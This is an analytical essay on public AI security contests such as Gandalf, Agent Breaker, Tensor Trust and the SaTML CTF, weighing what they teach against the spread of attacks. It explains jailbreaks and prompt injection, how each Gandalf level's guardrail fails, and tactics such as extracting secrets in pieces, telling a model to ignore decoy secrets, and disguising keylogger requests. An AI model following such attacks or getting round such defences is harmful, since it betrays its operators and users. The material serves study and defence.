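# Public AI security contests: do they build safety skills or spread attack techniques?

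## What is an AI security contest, and where did the idea come from?

An AI security contest is an event or game in which an organiser invites the public to attack an AI system, with permission and under rules, and rewards those who succeed. The reward may be prize money, a place on a leaderboard or just access to the next level of the game. Companies, universities and governments have run these contests since 2023, for periods ranging from a weekend to years. The target is nearly always built on a large language model. The developer of such a model first trains it on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

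A business that builds its own product on such a model usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that define the model's purpose and what it must not do. Users do not normally see it. The system prompt often also serves as a guardrail, which is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a model from doing what it should not. Some guardrails are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and can block the exchange.

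Attacks on these systems go by two main names. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as help with building a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct prompt injection) or hide it in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page (indirect prompt injection). In the indirect form, the victim can be a user who typed nothing unusual. This form matters most for AI agents, which take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its tools. The terminology is not settled. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) uses "prompt attack" throughout because some authors use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form,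 and it counts jailbreaks as direct attacks.

All of these attacks exploit one property of language models. Pfister and colleagues explain that a model does not strictly separate the developer's commands from everything else it reads; instructions, questions and documents all reach it as text. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, add that the ability to follow plain-language instructions is also what makes the models useful, so they regard the weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". With ordinary software, a vendor can often close a particular hole, and researchers can then describe it in public at fairly low risk. A developer who hears of a new attack on a language model can train against it or filter for it, but a reworded version may still get through.

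Red teaming is the professional term for attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. *garak* (2024), a paper that introduces a tool for probing language models, traces the term to warfare and notes its wide use in computer security. Companies have long paid small teams of specialists to do this work. A public contest opens some of it to outsiders, in a format older than the language models being attacked.

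### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players prove that an attack worked by retrieving a hidden string of text, called the flag. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains why flags caught on. The organiser puts the flag where only a working attack can reach it and publishes the format that flags take. Players who find one therefore know at once that their attack has worked, and they can submit the string for points without anyone having to judge the attack.

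The first well-known contest of this kind took place in 1996 at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to CTF Wiki, the contest had no clear rules until 2001, enthusiasts ran it in their spare time, and teams had to bring their own targets. However, *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018) dates the first formal organisation to 2000. A blog post, *The first defcons* (2006), includes a recollection by the conference's founder, Jeff Moss, that the man who won the first two contests had memorised the entire attack and won using a keyboard without a monitor.

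Universities took up the format within a few years. Giovanni Vigna ran live security exercises for his students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2001 and 2002, and these grew into the iCTF contest. Fourteen teams from around the United States competed in its first long-distance edition in December 2003, according to the contest's home page, Shellphish's *iCTF*. The claim that attacking systems is a good way to learn security is therefore about two decades older than public contests in attacking language models, which began in 2023.

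Most security contests take one of two forms. In the "Jeopardy" form, named after the American quiz show, the organiser sets a board of separate puzzles and players solve them in any order. In the attack-defence form, each team must protect its own machines while breaking into those of the other teams. Trickel, Disperati and colleagues argue in *Shell We Play A Game?* that every type of contest builds security skills, but they single out attack-defence as a teaching tool. Most organisers still choose Jeopardy, which is easier to run and keeps strong teams from disrupting weak ones. Janse van Rensburg and Baker concede that it is also more of a game and less like real security work. They also describe a variant for beginners, the "hack quest", in which each solved puzzle opens the next and the difficulty rises slowly. The most popular AI contest uses this format.

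### Why language models suit the format

Conventional CTFs are too technical for most people. The standard puzzles involve taking apart compiled programs, breaking flawed cryptography or exploiting a web server, and a beginner needs months of study to understand the harder ones. Mateo Rojas-Carulla, chief scientist of the security company Lakera, said in GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf* that "Everyone is now a hacker, essentially," because an attack on a language model is a piece of writing.

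Lakera sells protection against such attacks, so its chief scientist has a reason to make them sound easy. He is right in the narrow sense that a player needs no code to begin, but finishing is harder, according to the company's own figures.

The flag also carries over to AI contests. An organiser can put a secret in the system prompt, tell the model not to reveal it, and challenge players to extract it. If a player gets the secret, the defence has failed. This is a much clearer test than judging whether a model's answer was "harmful", because reasonable judges may well disagree about that.

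### Gandalf, level by level

Gandalf, the game that made the idea popular, came out of a hackathon at Lakera in April 2023, where one team built defences for a model holding a password and another team tried to get the password out. Lakera put a version online that May. The player chats with the model and enters the password in a separate field to open the next level. Levels can differ in the system prompt, any check on the player's message and any check on the model's reply. Lakera has published the settings for the seven original levels.

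At level 1, the system prompt contains the password but does not tell the model to protect it, so the level serves as a tutorial. Level 2 adds an instruction not to reveal the password. It still has no checks, and it shows that an instruction alone does little to stop a persistent user. Level 3 adds a simple filter that blocks any reply containing the exact password but misses altered forms of the word.

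Level 4 replaces the filter with a second language model, which checks the player's message and the reply together for a leak of the secret. This works far better than the filter, and Lakera counts the level among the hardest of the seven. But the second model checks only one exchange at a time, so it can miss a secret that leaks in pieces over several exchanges.

Level 5 drops the check on replies and instead blocks any message from the player that contains one of two forbidden words, a defence Lakera itself calls naive. Level 6 replaces the word filter with a language model that decides whether the player is asking about the password. This level turned out easier than its designers expected, because the model let indirect questions through. Level 7 combines the defences of levels 3, 4 and 6, so the player's message must look innocent and the reply must contain no visible trace of the password.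 Lakera keeps changing the final level, which comes after level 7.

The automatic check has a small flaw, which is that it records a partly guessed password as a full success. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that players who have part of a flag made of real words can guess the rest, whereas a random string forces them to recover all of it. Gandalf's passwords are mostly dictionary words, so a player who extracts a few letters or a broad hint can guess the whole password. This is arguably fair in a game about leaks, since a guessable secret has leaked, but it means the game counts attacks of very unequal strength as "solved".

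About twenty days after the release, Lakera had counted close to 9 million interactions from more than 200,000 users, and said 8% of users had got past level 7. By mid-2024 the game had passed one million players, with over 40 million prompts and password guesses, and Lakera said almost 17% of players had reached the final level. The Stack, a technology news site, reported at about the same time that 200,000 people had completed all seven levels, which is roughly consistent with that share. Lakera has not explained why the share doubled. Players may have improved, or later ones may have had help, since Lakera's own walkthrough includes messages that worked, behind a spoiler warning. The completion rate doesn't distinguish players who found a solution themselves from those who pasted one in. All these numbers come from Lakera, which also uses the game as a main marketing channel.

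### From a chatbot to agents

In response to players' complaints that Gandalf was not realistic enough, Lakera launched Gandalf: Agent Breaker on 3 September 2025 (Kaser, 2025). Players face ten mock applications modelled on products that Lakera has seen in use. One is a legal assistant that retrieves court documents and emails summaries to clients, and the player has to make it disclose the name of a protected witness. Another is a travel planner that gathers tips from the web, and the player has to make it pass a malicious link to a holidaymaker. Players type to the AI directly in some applications, but in others they control only a document, a web page or a tool description, so the game covers indirect prompt injection, which the original game hardly touched.

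Each application has five levels, and the early ones rely only on the system prompt. Lakera explains that later levels add a classifier that compares the player's apparent intention with a list of permitted actions, a language model that screens for malicious instructions and, at the top level, the company's commercial filter.

The game has no single password to steal, so it uses a score instead of a flag. A scoring program compares what the application did with what the attacker wanted and awards between 0 and 100 points; 75 opens the next level. Depending on the task, the program may measure how closely an output matches a reference text, check whether the agent called the right tool, or use another language model to judge the result. Partial success earns points, which suits systems that can respond differently to the same attack, but whether a player passes depends on where the designers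 set the scale. The game also assigns each player one of several commercial models at random and keeps a separate leaderboard for each model, because some are easier to break than others.

Before the launch, Lakera tried the game, which people can start without any training, on 947 users. Bazinska and colleagues, of Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, report that this trial produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75. If each distinct text counts as one attempt, just under 6% of attacks succeeded.

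### Four formats

Gandalf is one of several kinds of contest, and people arguing about "AI hacking contests" often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds in mind. The table sorts the contests by what players attack, what they get for it, and what happens to the attacks afterward.

| Format | Target | Reward | Fate of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent practice game | A mock application, always open | The next level, a leaderboard place | The organiser keeps them, may build products from them and may release a selection |
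| Timed contest | One or more models, for days or weeks | Prize money or a ranking | Organisers and sponsors analyse them, often with a paper or dataset afterwards |
| Attack-and-defence contest | Defences written by other players | Points for breaking in and for holding out | The organiser can match each attack with the defence it beat |
| Bug bounty | A company's real product or a coming release | Payment for each accepted report of a flaw | The company usually receives them in confidence and decides what to publish |

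The categories overlap. Agent Breaker is a practice game, but Lakera also offers companies custom levels built on their own unreleased applications, with a prize pool, which makes those levels a timed contest or something close to a bounty. Lakera uses the data it collects from the original Gandalf in its commercial filter and has published some of it. Pfister and colleagues released their data under a licence that forbids offensive use without the consent of the system's owner. For the agent version, Bazinska and colleagues published the weaker attacks and withheld the most effective. The last column of the table describes only the organiser's copy of the attacks. In every format the player also has a copy, and whether it spreads depends on the rules and on whether the player is willing to follow them.

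### 2023 to 2026

Several public contests on language models began in 2023. Gandalf opened in May, and DEF CON hosted a large public exercise on chatbots from several companies in August. The prize competition HackAPrompt also began that year, as did Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote protective prompts and attacked one another's. In 2024, Lakera ran a special Gandalf at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, and counted over 500 participants in attacking and defending teams. The company Gray Swan opened its Arena, a permanent site for prize contests, the same year. In October and November, Lakera also ran a randomised edition of Gandalf for research. Attention moved to agents in 2025, and Agent Breaker appeared on 3 September. On 16 September, the security firm Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera (Datasite, 2025). Check Point advertised "80 million-plus adversarial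 patterns" from Gandalf as part of the purchase but did not define a pattern. By 2026, AI was also being used on the attacking side. Researchers separately ran four autonomous AI agents on the puzzles from a live CTF with 41 human participants, and the best agent would have come second. DEF CON's 2026 qualifying round barred teams that were wholly or mainly autonomous and required the others to declare how much AI they used. In July, the auditing company OtterSec offered $100,000 for new formats in which a human player's skill would still count.

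### The dispute

In its announcement of Agent Breaker, Lakera argues for the contests on the grounds that a defender needs the attacker's mindset and gets it by "understanding weaknesses by exploiting them". But a player who clears level 7 gets some practice and also produces a text that the game has confirmed can get past a layered defence. A puzzle in an ordinary CTF is typically a machine that someone broke on purpose and that exists nowhere else, so a solution to it doesn't work on anything outside the contest. Agent Breaker's mock applications are artificial too, but they use models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others sell to businesses.

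Techniques also enter the contests from outside. David Haber, Lakera's chief executive, told The Stack that when researchers publish a new type of attack, people are trying it on Gandalf within minutes. He offered this as evidence of how lively the game is, but it also means that a game can spread a technique to many people without having produced it. Bazinska and colleagues accept that attack data can help both attackers and defenders. They argue, however, that each attack is so closely fitted to its own mock application that moving it elsewhere takes work and makes it much less effective.

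Whether that reply succeeds is an empirical question, one of three that the debate tends to conflate. The first is what players learn, specifically whether someone who has beaten Gandalf understands why the defence failed and could build a better one. The second is what defenders learn from the record of attacks. They could learn a great deal even if the players learned nothing, because a company can improve a filter using attempts by people who didn't understand what they were doing. The third is what misusers gain. This depends on transfer, which is whether an attack also works on a model or task other than the one it was made for, and on marginal uplift, which is what the published attack adds to what a would-be misuser could already do or find. An attack that works only on one imaginary travel planner and resembles a hundred others already online adds next to nothing, but a reliable jailbreak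 for a current commercial model, published before its developer has had time to respond, might add a good deal.

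## What do players learn?

People who call a contest educational may mean that players enjoyed it, became more confident, learned facts or gained skills. Organisers often fail to distinguish these four outcomes. Enjoyment and confidence are usually measured with questionnaires, which ask players how much fun they had or how well they think they could now attack a chatbot. Psychologists call this belief in one's own ability at a task self-efficacy. Measuring knowledge requires a quiz or exam, which might ask why the filter at Gandalf's level 3 is easy to evade, and measuring skill requires a scored practical task. The four outcomes don't always go together, since a beginner can leave a game thrilled and confident after pasting in a friend's attack, and an expert can beat every level of a game she finds dull.

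Researchers need a pre-test to measure learning, because a player who scores well at the end may have been just as good at the start. They also need a comparison group of similar people who spent the time on something else, such as an ordinary lesson, to see whether that would have worked equally well. To find out whether a gain lasts, they have to test people again weeks or months later.

### Attacking AI in the classroom

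Evidence that players enjoy themselves is the easiest to collect and the weakest. In an interview that OpenAI published, Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, describes an assignment called Hack Your Grade. Students talk to a chatbot that has instructions not to award A's, and the grade they get from it is their real grade for the assignment. They called it fun and told Bent that it helped them think like a hacker. The grade is arguably a crude test of skill, since a student with an A has got past the chatbot's instructions. But some students got the grade they wanted through sheer persistence, and Bent gives no figures for how the class did.

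In a graduate cybersecurity course described in a January 2026 case study, sixteen students spent two weeks attacking a practice system that looks up documents and passes them to a language model. They averaged 88% on a quiz at the end, and 90% reported more confidence. This is one of the few AI exercises that tested knowledge, but the 88% means little without a score from before the module. Graduate students in cybersecurity may have known many of the answers already, or the questions may have been easy. The confidence figure is also odd, since 90% of 16 is not a whole number. Perhaps not everyone answered. In a class of that size, each student accounts for about six percentage points.

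Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* focused on students' confidence. The participants were 12 girls in Heverin's own cybersecurity class at the Baldwin School in Pennsylvania. From late September to early November 2025, they watched demonstrations of attacks, tried their own on several language models and logged the results in a spreadsheet. What Heverin calls prompt injection is mostly jailbreaking. The students rated their confidence on ten questions before and after the project. Their mean confidence that they could successfully test an attack against a model rose from 1.08 to 4.75, where 1 meant "not at all confident".

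That is a large rise, but much of it comes from how low the girls' confidence was at the start. On the question about testing several models, 11 of the 12 began at "not at all confident", a reasonable answer from someone new to the idea. Six weeks of almost any teaching on the subject would have raised their confidence. Heverin was both teacher and researcher, and concedes that this may have affected some of what the students wrote.

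The students' work also offers some evidence of skill. Early in the project they asked models outright for the code of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and later they disguised the request well enough to get past some models' safeguards. But Heverin reports no scores on a common task, so we can't tell how much they improved, or how much of the improvement came from copying the demonstrations. Heverin also argues that the girls grew more responsible as they grew more skilled, based on what they told their teacher. One said, "I am very ethical, so everything is okay". These statements are weak evidence, because students would be unlikely to tell their teacher anything else.

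The largest of the classroom studies involved no attack game, which makes it a useful comparison. *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 244 students at Virginia Tech before and after a computer science course. The course covered the risks of language models through lectures and an assignment in which students built a chatbot and wrote about its ethics. Students answered one open question about the security concerns that language models raise, and two researchers sorted the answers by topic. No student mentioned prompt injection before the course, but some did afterwards, and fewer answered that they didn't know.

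So lectures can teach students to name the threat, and a contest has to do better than that for its organiser to claim a special advantage. But students can name a threat without understanding it, and the researchers counted what students mentioned without checking whether it was correct. One student who named prompt injection after the course also listed the concern that language models are open source, which is untrue of many of the best-known ones. The final survey came some weeks after the lecture on prompt injection, so a few students had remembered the term for at least that long. Nizamani and colleagues say they do not know whether the awareness lasts beyond the course or changes what students do.

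*Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training platform from Taiwan that is closer to a contest. In a series of increasingly complex scenarios, learners attack a model, analyse its weaknesses and work through defences with guidance. According to the abstract, learning by doing is effective, but it gives no number of learners and no test result. The paper shows that people can build such a platform, but not what learners gain from it.

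| Study | Learners | Outcome measured | Measure beforehand | Comparison group | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate module | 16 | Knowledge, confidence | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Heverin | 12 | Confidence | Survey | None | None |
| Nizamani and colleagues | 244 | Knowledge (threats named) | Survey | None | None after the course |
| *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* | Not given | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

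The lack of a comparison group is the most serious of these gaps. Heverin's students might have become just as confident by watching the demonstrations without attacking anything, and the Virginia Tech students might have picked up the term "prompt injection" from the news. A pre-test can't rule out either possibility. The surveys show that students felt surer, or had more to say, after a course than before it, which is of some use to a teacher deciding whether to try such a lesson, but they cannot show that the attacking helped.

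### The HackerOne and Hack The Box contest

Public contests draw far more people than a classroom and log much of what players do. In September 2025 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, which sells hands-on security training, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. In most of them, players had to extract data that an AI system was supposed to protect, though in some they had to get the system to make a wrong judgement, such as giving a support ticket too high a priority.

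*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the platform's logs. Of 504 people who registered, 217 were active. About 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge, 34% solved the last one, and 72 players solved all 11. The paper describes two populations, an elite that solved everything and a large group that "solved very little". *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 and z4nn, 2025), a post on Hack The Box's blog, calls this a "clear skills gap" that training and better challenge design can help to close. Hack The Box sells training, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

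The figures only weakly support this claim. Bozdemir and colleagues count players as active only if they solved at least one challenge, and nearly everyone who solved any challenge solved the easiest one, so the 98% is close to true by definition. Among everyone who registered, the figure is 42%. The other 287 registrants solved nothing, and the paper does not separate those who tried and failed from those who never took part. That distinction matters for a claim about learning, because someone who struggled for three evenings and gave up had a very different experience from someone who forgot about the event.

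The median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges. The paper counts 124 players with at least ten solves and 1,772 correct flags in total, so the remaining 93 players solved about five challenges each on average. Ability certainly varied, but the results look more like a contest that most active players nearly finished, with a hard last challenge, than a split between two separate groups.

These numbers don't show how much players learned. Suppose two players each solve ten challenges. One has tested chatbots for a living for two years and meets nothing new all week. The other has never tried it before, fails for four days and then works out what the defences have in common. The second player has learned a great deal and the first nothing, but both get the same entry on the scoreboard. Moving from easy challenges to hard ones isn't evidence of learning either, because an expert can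 do that without improving. A measure of what each player could do before the contest would distinguish the two, but Bozdemir and colleagues report none.

Many players may have arrived with the skill they needed. They took a median of about 19 minutes from opening their first challenge to solving one, and 158 of the 217 did so within an hour. That left little time for learning, but the short times fit equally well with a first challenge that required almost no skill.

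A solve is also an uncertain sign that the player understood the weakness. Some teams beat the final challenge without using the feature that the intended attack relied on. Bozdemir and colleagues accepted these solutions, which was reasonable because the contest scored results, not methods, but those teams may have missed the intended lesson. Language models also respond unpredictably, so the same message can fail several times and then work, and a player who doesn't know this may think the last small change of wording made the difference. Bozdemir and colleagues call the same 217 entrants "players" in some places and "teams" in others, so it is unclear whether each solve belongs to one person. A player may also have pasted in someone else's attack or had an AI assistant write it.

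Bozdemir and colleagues infer that people are better at manipulating a model than at getting secrets out of it, because active players succeeded 82.5% of the time on challenges about misleading the system's judgement and 74.6% on those about extracting data. But only two challenges were about misleading judgement, while nine were about extracting data, including the very hard final. Without the final, the average for data extraction rises to about 80%. The remaining gap of under three points, between two challenges and eight others, could easily come from how hard the designers happened to make them.

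### Evidence from conventional capture the flag

Teachers have used capture the flag (CTF) in security courses for much longer, and a few researchers have compared it with other teaching methods, which the AI studies have not done. *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared the two in an introductory security class, where the traditional exercises gave step-by-step instructions. Students were significantly more motivated by the CTF-style exercises, but their results on the related exam questions did not differ significantly.

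Cole presents this as good news, since students enjoyed themselves more without learning less. The lack of a significant difference in one class doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, but it also doesn't support the claim that contests teach better than lessons. Still, motivation probably matters more outside a course than inside it. Students in a required class do the exercise either way, but most people who play Gandalf at home would presumably never have sat through a lecture on prompt injection, so they would benefit even if the game taught them only as much as a lecture would.

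In *Effectiveness of CTF education*, Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues (2022) report no clear evidence that participants improved during a contest. The researchers, based in the Netherlands, ran a three-day national school CTF and repeated it with computer science students, adding quiz questions and questions about attitude to the usual challenges. Three days may be too short for much improvement to show. Participants who liked CTFs did not necessarily perform well, and those who performed well did not necessarily become more interested, so enjoyment should not be treated as a measure of skill. The researchers also point out that a solved challenge, like a correct answer in a written exam, shows that a participant could do the task but not whether they learned it by taking part.

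A flag seems to be decent evidence that a student understands that particular challenge, but weaker evidence about the subject as a whole. Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, set two CTFs as homework in a course in Singapore and compared the scores with other marks for the 37 students, out of 120, who agreed to take part. The correlation between CTF score and exam mark was moderate at best, at 0.31, or 0.49 with optional bonus challenges included (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is partly because students had almost a month for each assignment and could use hints without penalty, so at least half of them got full marks and the scores barely separated strong students from weak ones. Vykopal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chothia and Novakovic, who found that students' flags closely matched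 their marks for written answers about the same challenges.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of security contests for schools, concludes that they are an effective way to acquire technical skills. Some of its evidence is self-reported, such as the over 90% of participants in one series of camps who reported a better understanding of security. Stronger evidence comes from a programme in which a notable number of participants carried out return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of the target program's own code and that students normally meet at university. Hardly any schoolchild arrives able to do that, so the lack of a pre-test matters much less, though the teaching around the challenges may deserve as much credit as the challenges do. In AI contests, a successful attack can't show learning without a pre-test, because everyone arrives able to write a persuasive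 message and the attack may need nothing more.

Nam's systematic review of 12 empirical studies of gamified security training is more cautious. It describes the training's true effectiveness as uncertain and criticises researchers for overlooking novelty and duration. People often try harder at something new, and researchers running a short study can mistake that extra effort for a lasting benefit. In *Enhancing Security Awareness Through Gamified Approaches*, Ahmed, Ezealor and colleagues (2024) report that participants' scores in a game about smart electricity meter security rose by 40%, 35% and 29% at three levels of difficulty. This is evidence of increased knowledge, which most AI contests lack, but the scores alone don't show how much of the gain would remain once the game became familiar. Ahmed and colleagues also note that users praised several earlier security games, but nobody evaluated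 what those users had learned.

What players can learn also depends on what the challenges are about. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021), by Valdemar Švábenský and colleagues, examined 15,963 written solutions that players had published since 2012 and matched their keywords to the topics of formal security curricula. Cryptography and network security dominated. Human aspects of security got little attention, among them social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access or information. (The method shows what the challenges covered, of course, and not what anyone took away from them.)

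Most attacks on a language model rely on persuasion, so AI security contests might also teach players to recognise when someone is trying to deceive them. Bozdemir and colleagues describe some of the tactics in their contest as social engineering of the machine, and Heverin's students grew more confident that they could relate prompt injection to the ways people get tricked. Neither study tested whether people who had beaten a chatbot were any better at recognising a fraudulent email. The skill may not transfer, because a trick that works on a language model may seem absurd to a person, and vice versa.

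### Beginners who get stuck

Even if players improve on average, some could learn nothing and leave. Vykopal and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain why competition puts beginners off. The tasks are usually too hard for them, and some are deliberately vague, so players have to guess what the designer meant. A player who submits a flag typically finds out only whether it is right, which doesn't help a beginner tell how close she is to the answer. Experienced players can cope with this and may even do more creative work without guidance, but novices take longer to learn a concept and miss essential parts of it. Mirkovic, Tabor and colleagues (2015), in *Engaging Novices in Cybersecurity Competitions*, likewise warn that competitions may discourage newcomers who lack background in one of the required areas, and propose small contests within a class instead.

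AI games avoid some of these difficulties. A newcomer can start without knowing how to program, and the model's replies give more information than a simple "wrong" would, since a player can see whether it refused outright, changed the subject or revealed part of the secret. Agent Breaker also gives partial scores, which show players when they are getting closer to a successful attack. But this feedback can mislead beginners because the model's behavior is unpredictable, as described above. They may drop a sound idea because it failed once by chance, or base a theory on a poor one that happened to work.

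The usual advice is to order challenges by difficulty. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) recommends this to keep both beginners and experienced players engaged, and Vykopal and colleagues wrote software that keeps a harder challenge locked until the player has solved an easier one. Gandalf works the same way, but its order isn't quite right, because the hard level 4 comes before level 5, which has a naive defence. A player who can't get past level 4 never sees level 5, whereas on an open board of puzzles they could try a different one.

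Hints are the other common remedy, and they often fail. In the Singapore course, the typical student still needed a day or more to solve some challenges after reading a hint. Only three of the 16 students who rated the hints found them much or very much useful. Some students who were stuck or in a hurry apparently turned to each other. Vykopal and colleagues found eight cases in which a student submitted the correct flag for one challenge as the answer to another. In two of those cases, the student had not yet unlocked the challenge the flag belonged to, so they are unlikely to have obtained it honestly.

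When beginners give up, surveys taken at the end of a contest also become biased. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest, 47 of the 93 players with fewer than ten solves never opened the final challenge. If an organiser surveys only the players who remain, most answers will come from people whom the contest suited, and the reported enjoyment and confidence will be too high.

### A trial that would settle it

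None of the AI studies described here could show that a contest teaches more than a lesson does, but a fairly ordinary trial could. The organiser would recruit people who had not yet played and give each of them a short attack task to measure their existing skill. The organiser would then randomly assign them to the contest or to a lesson of the same length, with worked examples of the same attacks and an explanation of why each defence failed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to enter a hacking contest are probably keener and more skilled than people who choose a lesson.

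The test would come about three months later, on systems that neither group had seen, with different models and guardrails. Someone who had only memorised a few phrases that beat Gandalf would do badly. Each participant should get several tasks and several tries at each, so that luck with an unpredictable model averages out. Participants should also explain in writing why an attack worked. The markers should not know which group each participant was in. The study could usefully ask about enjoyment and confidence too, mainly to see whether they predict the scores.

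The analysis of a trial has to include everyone assigned to a group, including those who gave up. If organisers had run the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest as a trial and tested only the active players, they would have dropped 287 of 504 people, and the contest would have looked far more effective than it was for everyone who signed up.

A contest can attract enough players for a trial. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which educators would generally regard as a medium-sized effect. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, it needs about 400 in each group. Classes of 12 and 16 are much too small for either, but 947 people tried Agent Breaker before it launched, which would have been enough even for the larger trial.

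If the contest group did clearly better, supporters would have the evidence they now lack. If the groups did equally well, as in Cole's class, contests could still be useful for reaching people who would never attend the lesson, and organisers could test that by adding a third group that received no teaching. The worst result for supporters would be a contest group that enjoyed itself more and felt more confident but scored no higher than the untaught group, because those players would trust their own judgement about AI security more than they should.

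## Do contest skills carry over to defence and to security work?

Even if a trial found that contests make people better attackers, an employer would still want to know whether those people could protect a system. Supporters assume they could, which is reasonable up to a point. A player who got past Gandalf's level 5 knows that attackers don't have to ask for the password outright and that a filter for the word "password" is a poor defence. Someone who has never attacked a chatbot may not realise this.

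But a defender has to stop messages that nobody has written yet while keeping the system useful to honest customers, whereas an attacker needs only one message to work once and doesn't have to know why it worked. Many of the decisions that make a system secure also come before anyone writes a prompt, such as whether the model needs access to the customer database, or whether an agent may send an email without a person's approval. Gandalf's players never face these decisions. For example, the obvious fix for Gandalf is to remove the password from the system prompt, but the game can't reward players for thinking of it.

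### Contests in which players defend

Some contests have players both attack and defend. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe one they ran for SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Each defending team had to protect a six-character secret in a model's system prompt. It could add instructions to the prompt, write a short program to alter the model's replies, and have a language model edit them too. Because a chatbot could protect its secret by refusing every request, the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

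The attacking teams could practise on each defence as much as they liked. In the scored round, they lost points for every new chat and had ten guesses at each secret. All 44 defences failed at least once. Attackers extracted a secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, including practice, a success rate of 4% per chat. The defences look fairly strong by that measure, but weaker against a determined attacker, who doesn't stop after one chat. Of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence it attacked, 610, just over half, eventually ended with the team extracting a secret.

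Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attack, so the skills may well overlap. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attackers often guessed correctly that other teams had built defences like their own. This suggests that defending helped people attack, whereas supporters of attack-only games need evidence that attacking helps people defend. The two teams may instead have been good at everything, and six prizes are too few to tell.

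The contest exposed mistakes in defence that players could ignore in an attack-only game. All three winning defences planted fake secrets in the prompt as decoys, but attackers noticed the same fakes recurring and told the model to ignore them. Some teams used a filter to check their guesses without spending a scored attempt, because the model replied differently when its answer contained the real secret. A team that sees its own filter help an attacker learns something useful about filters. However, Debenedetti and colleagues concede that the contest covered only extracting secrets, and that many of the methods apply only to six-character strings.

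*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents a game of the same name, set up as a mock bank, that runs continuously instead of in two rounds. Each player chooses an access code and protects an account by writing text that goes before and after whatever a visitor types. The model should reply "access granted" only to that code. The site won't save a code that doesn't open the account, so players can't win by locking everyone out. Attackers see neither the protective text nor the code. If they get in, they steal part of the balance, and if they fail, the defender earns a little.

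Players clearly learned from being attacked. Toyer and colleagues saw them take attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and reuse the useful parts against others. It is less clear that they learned to defend. By November 2023, players had written more than 39,000 distinct defences for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that ran the game. Toyer and colleagues wanted defences that would also suit other models, and kept only 3,839. They removed near-duplicates, defences with very long codes, and those whose code failed to open the account on at least two of three models, but don't report how many they removed for each reason. They say that many defences relied on quirks of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the skill of writing them loses its value when that model goes out of use.

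The game also doesn't let players check the access code with a few lines of ordinary software, the sensible solution, which a real bank would use so that a language model never sees the code. Players instead often wrote the code into their protective text, and attackers then tried to extract it.

GitHub's Secure Code Game comes closer to a developer's normal work. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* introduces the game's third season, in which players extract a secret from an application and then repair the application by changing both the code and the system prompt, while keeping it working. The six challenges cover writing system prompts, filtering user input, checking the model's output and having the model review its own answers.

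GitHub's game tests repairs weakly, because it asks players to prevent leaks from the prompts they used to break in. A player may block those prompts but not reworded versions of them. At SaTML, other people tested the defences, and every defence failed. GitHub says that over 10,000 developers have used the game to sharpen their skills, but that figure predates the AI season, and the evidence that their skills improved consists of testimonials. One developer says that the game "made me more cautious", which could be good or bad depending on what he is now cautious about.

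### Documenting flaws at DEF CON

At the DEF CON conference in August 2024, organisers asked players to show that an AI system contradicted its model card, rather than to capture a flag. A model card is the published description of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. The system consisted of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that screened for harmful requests and replies. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a panel judged every report on whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it conflicted with the card. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

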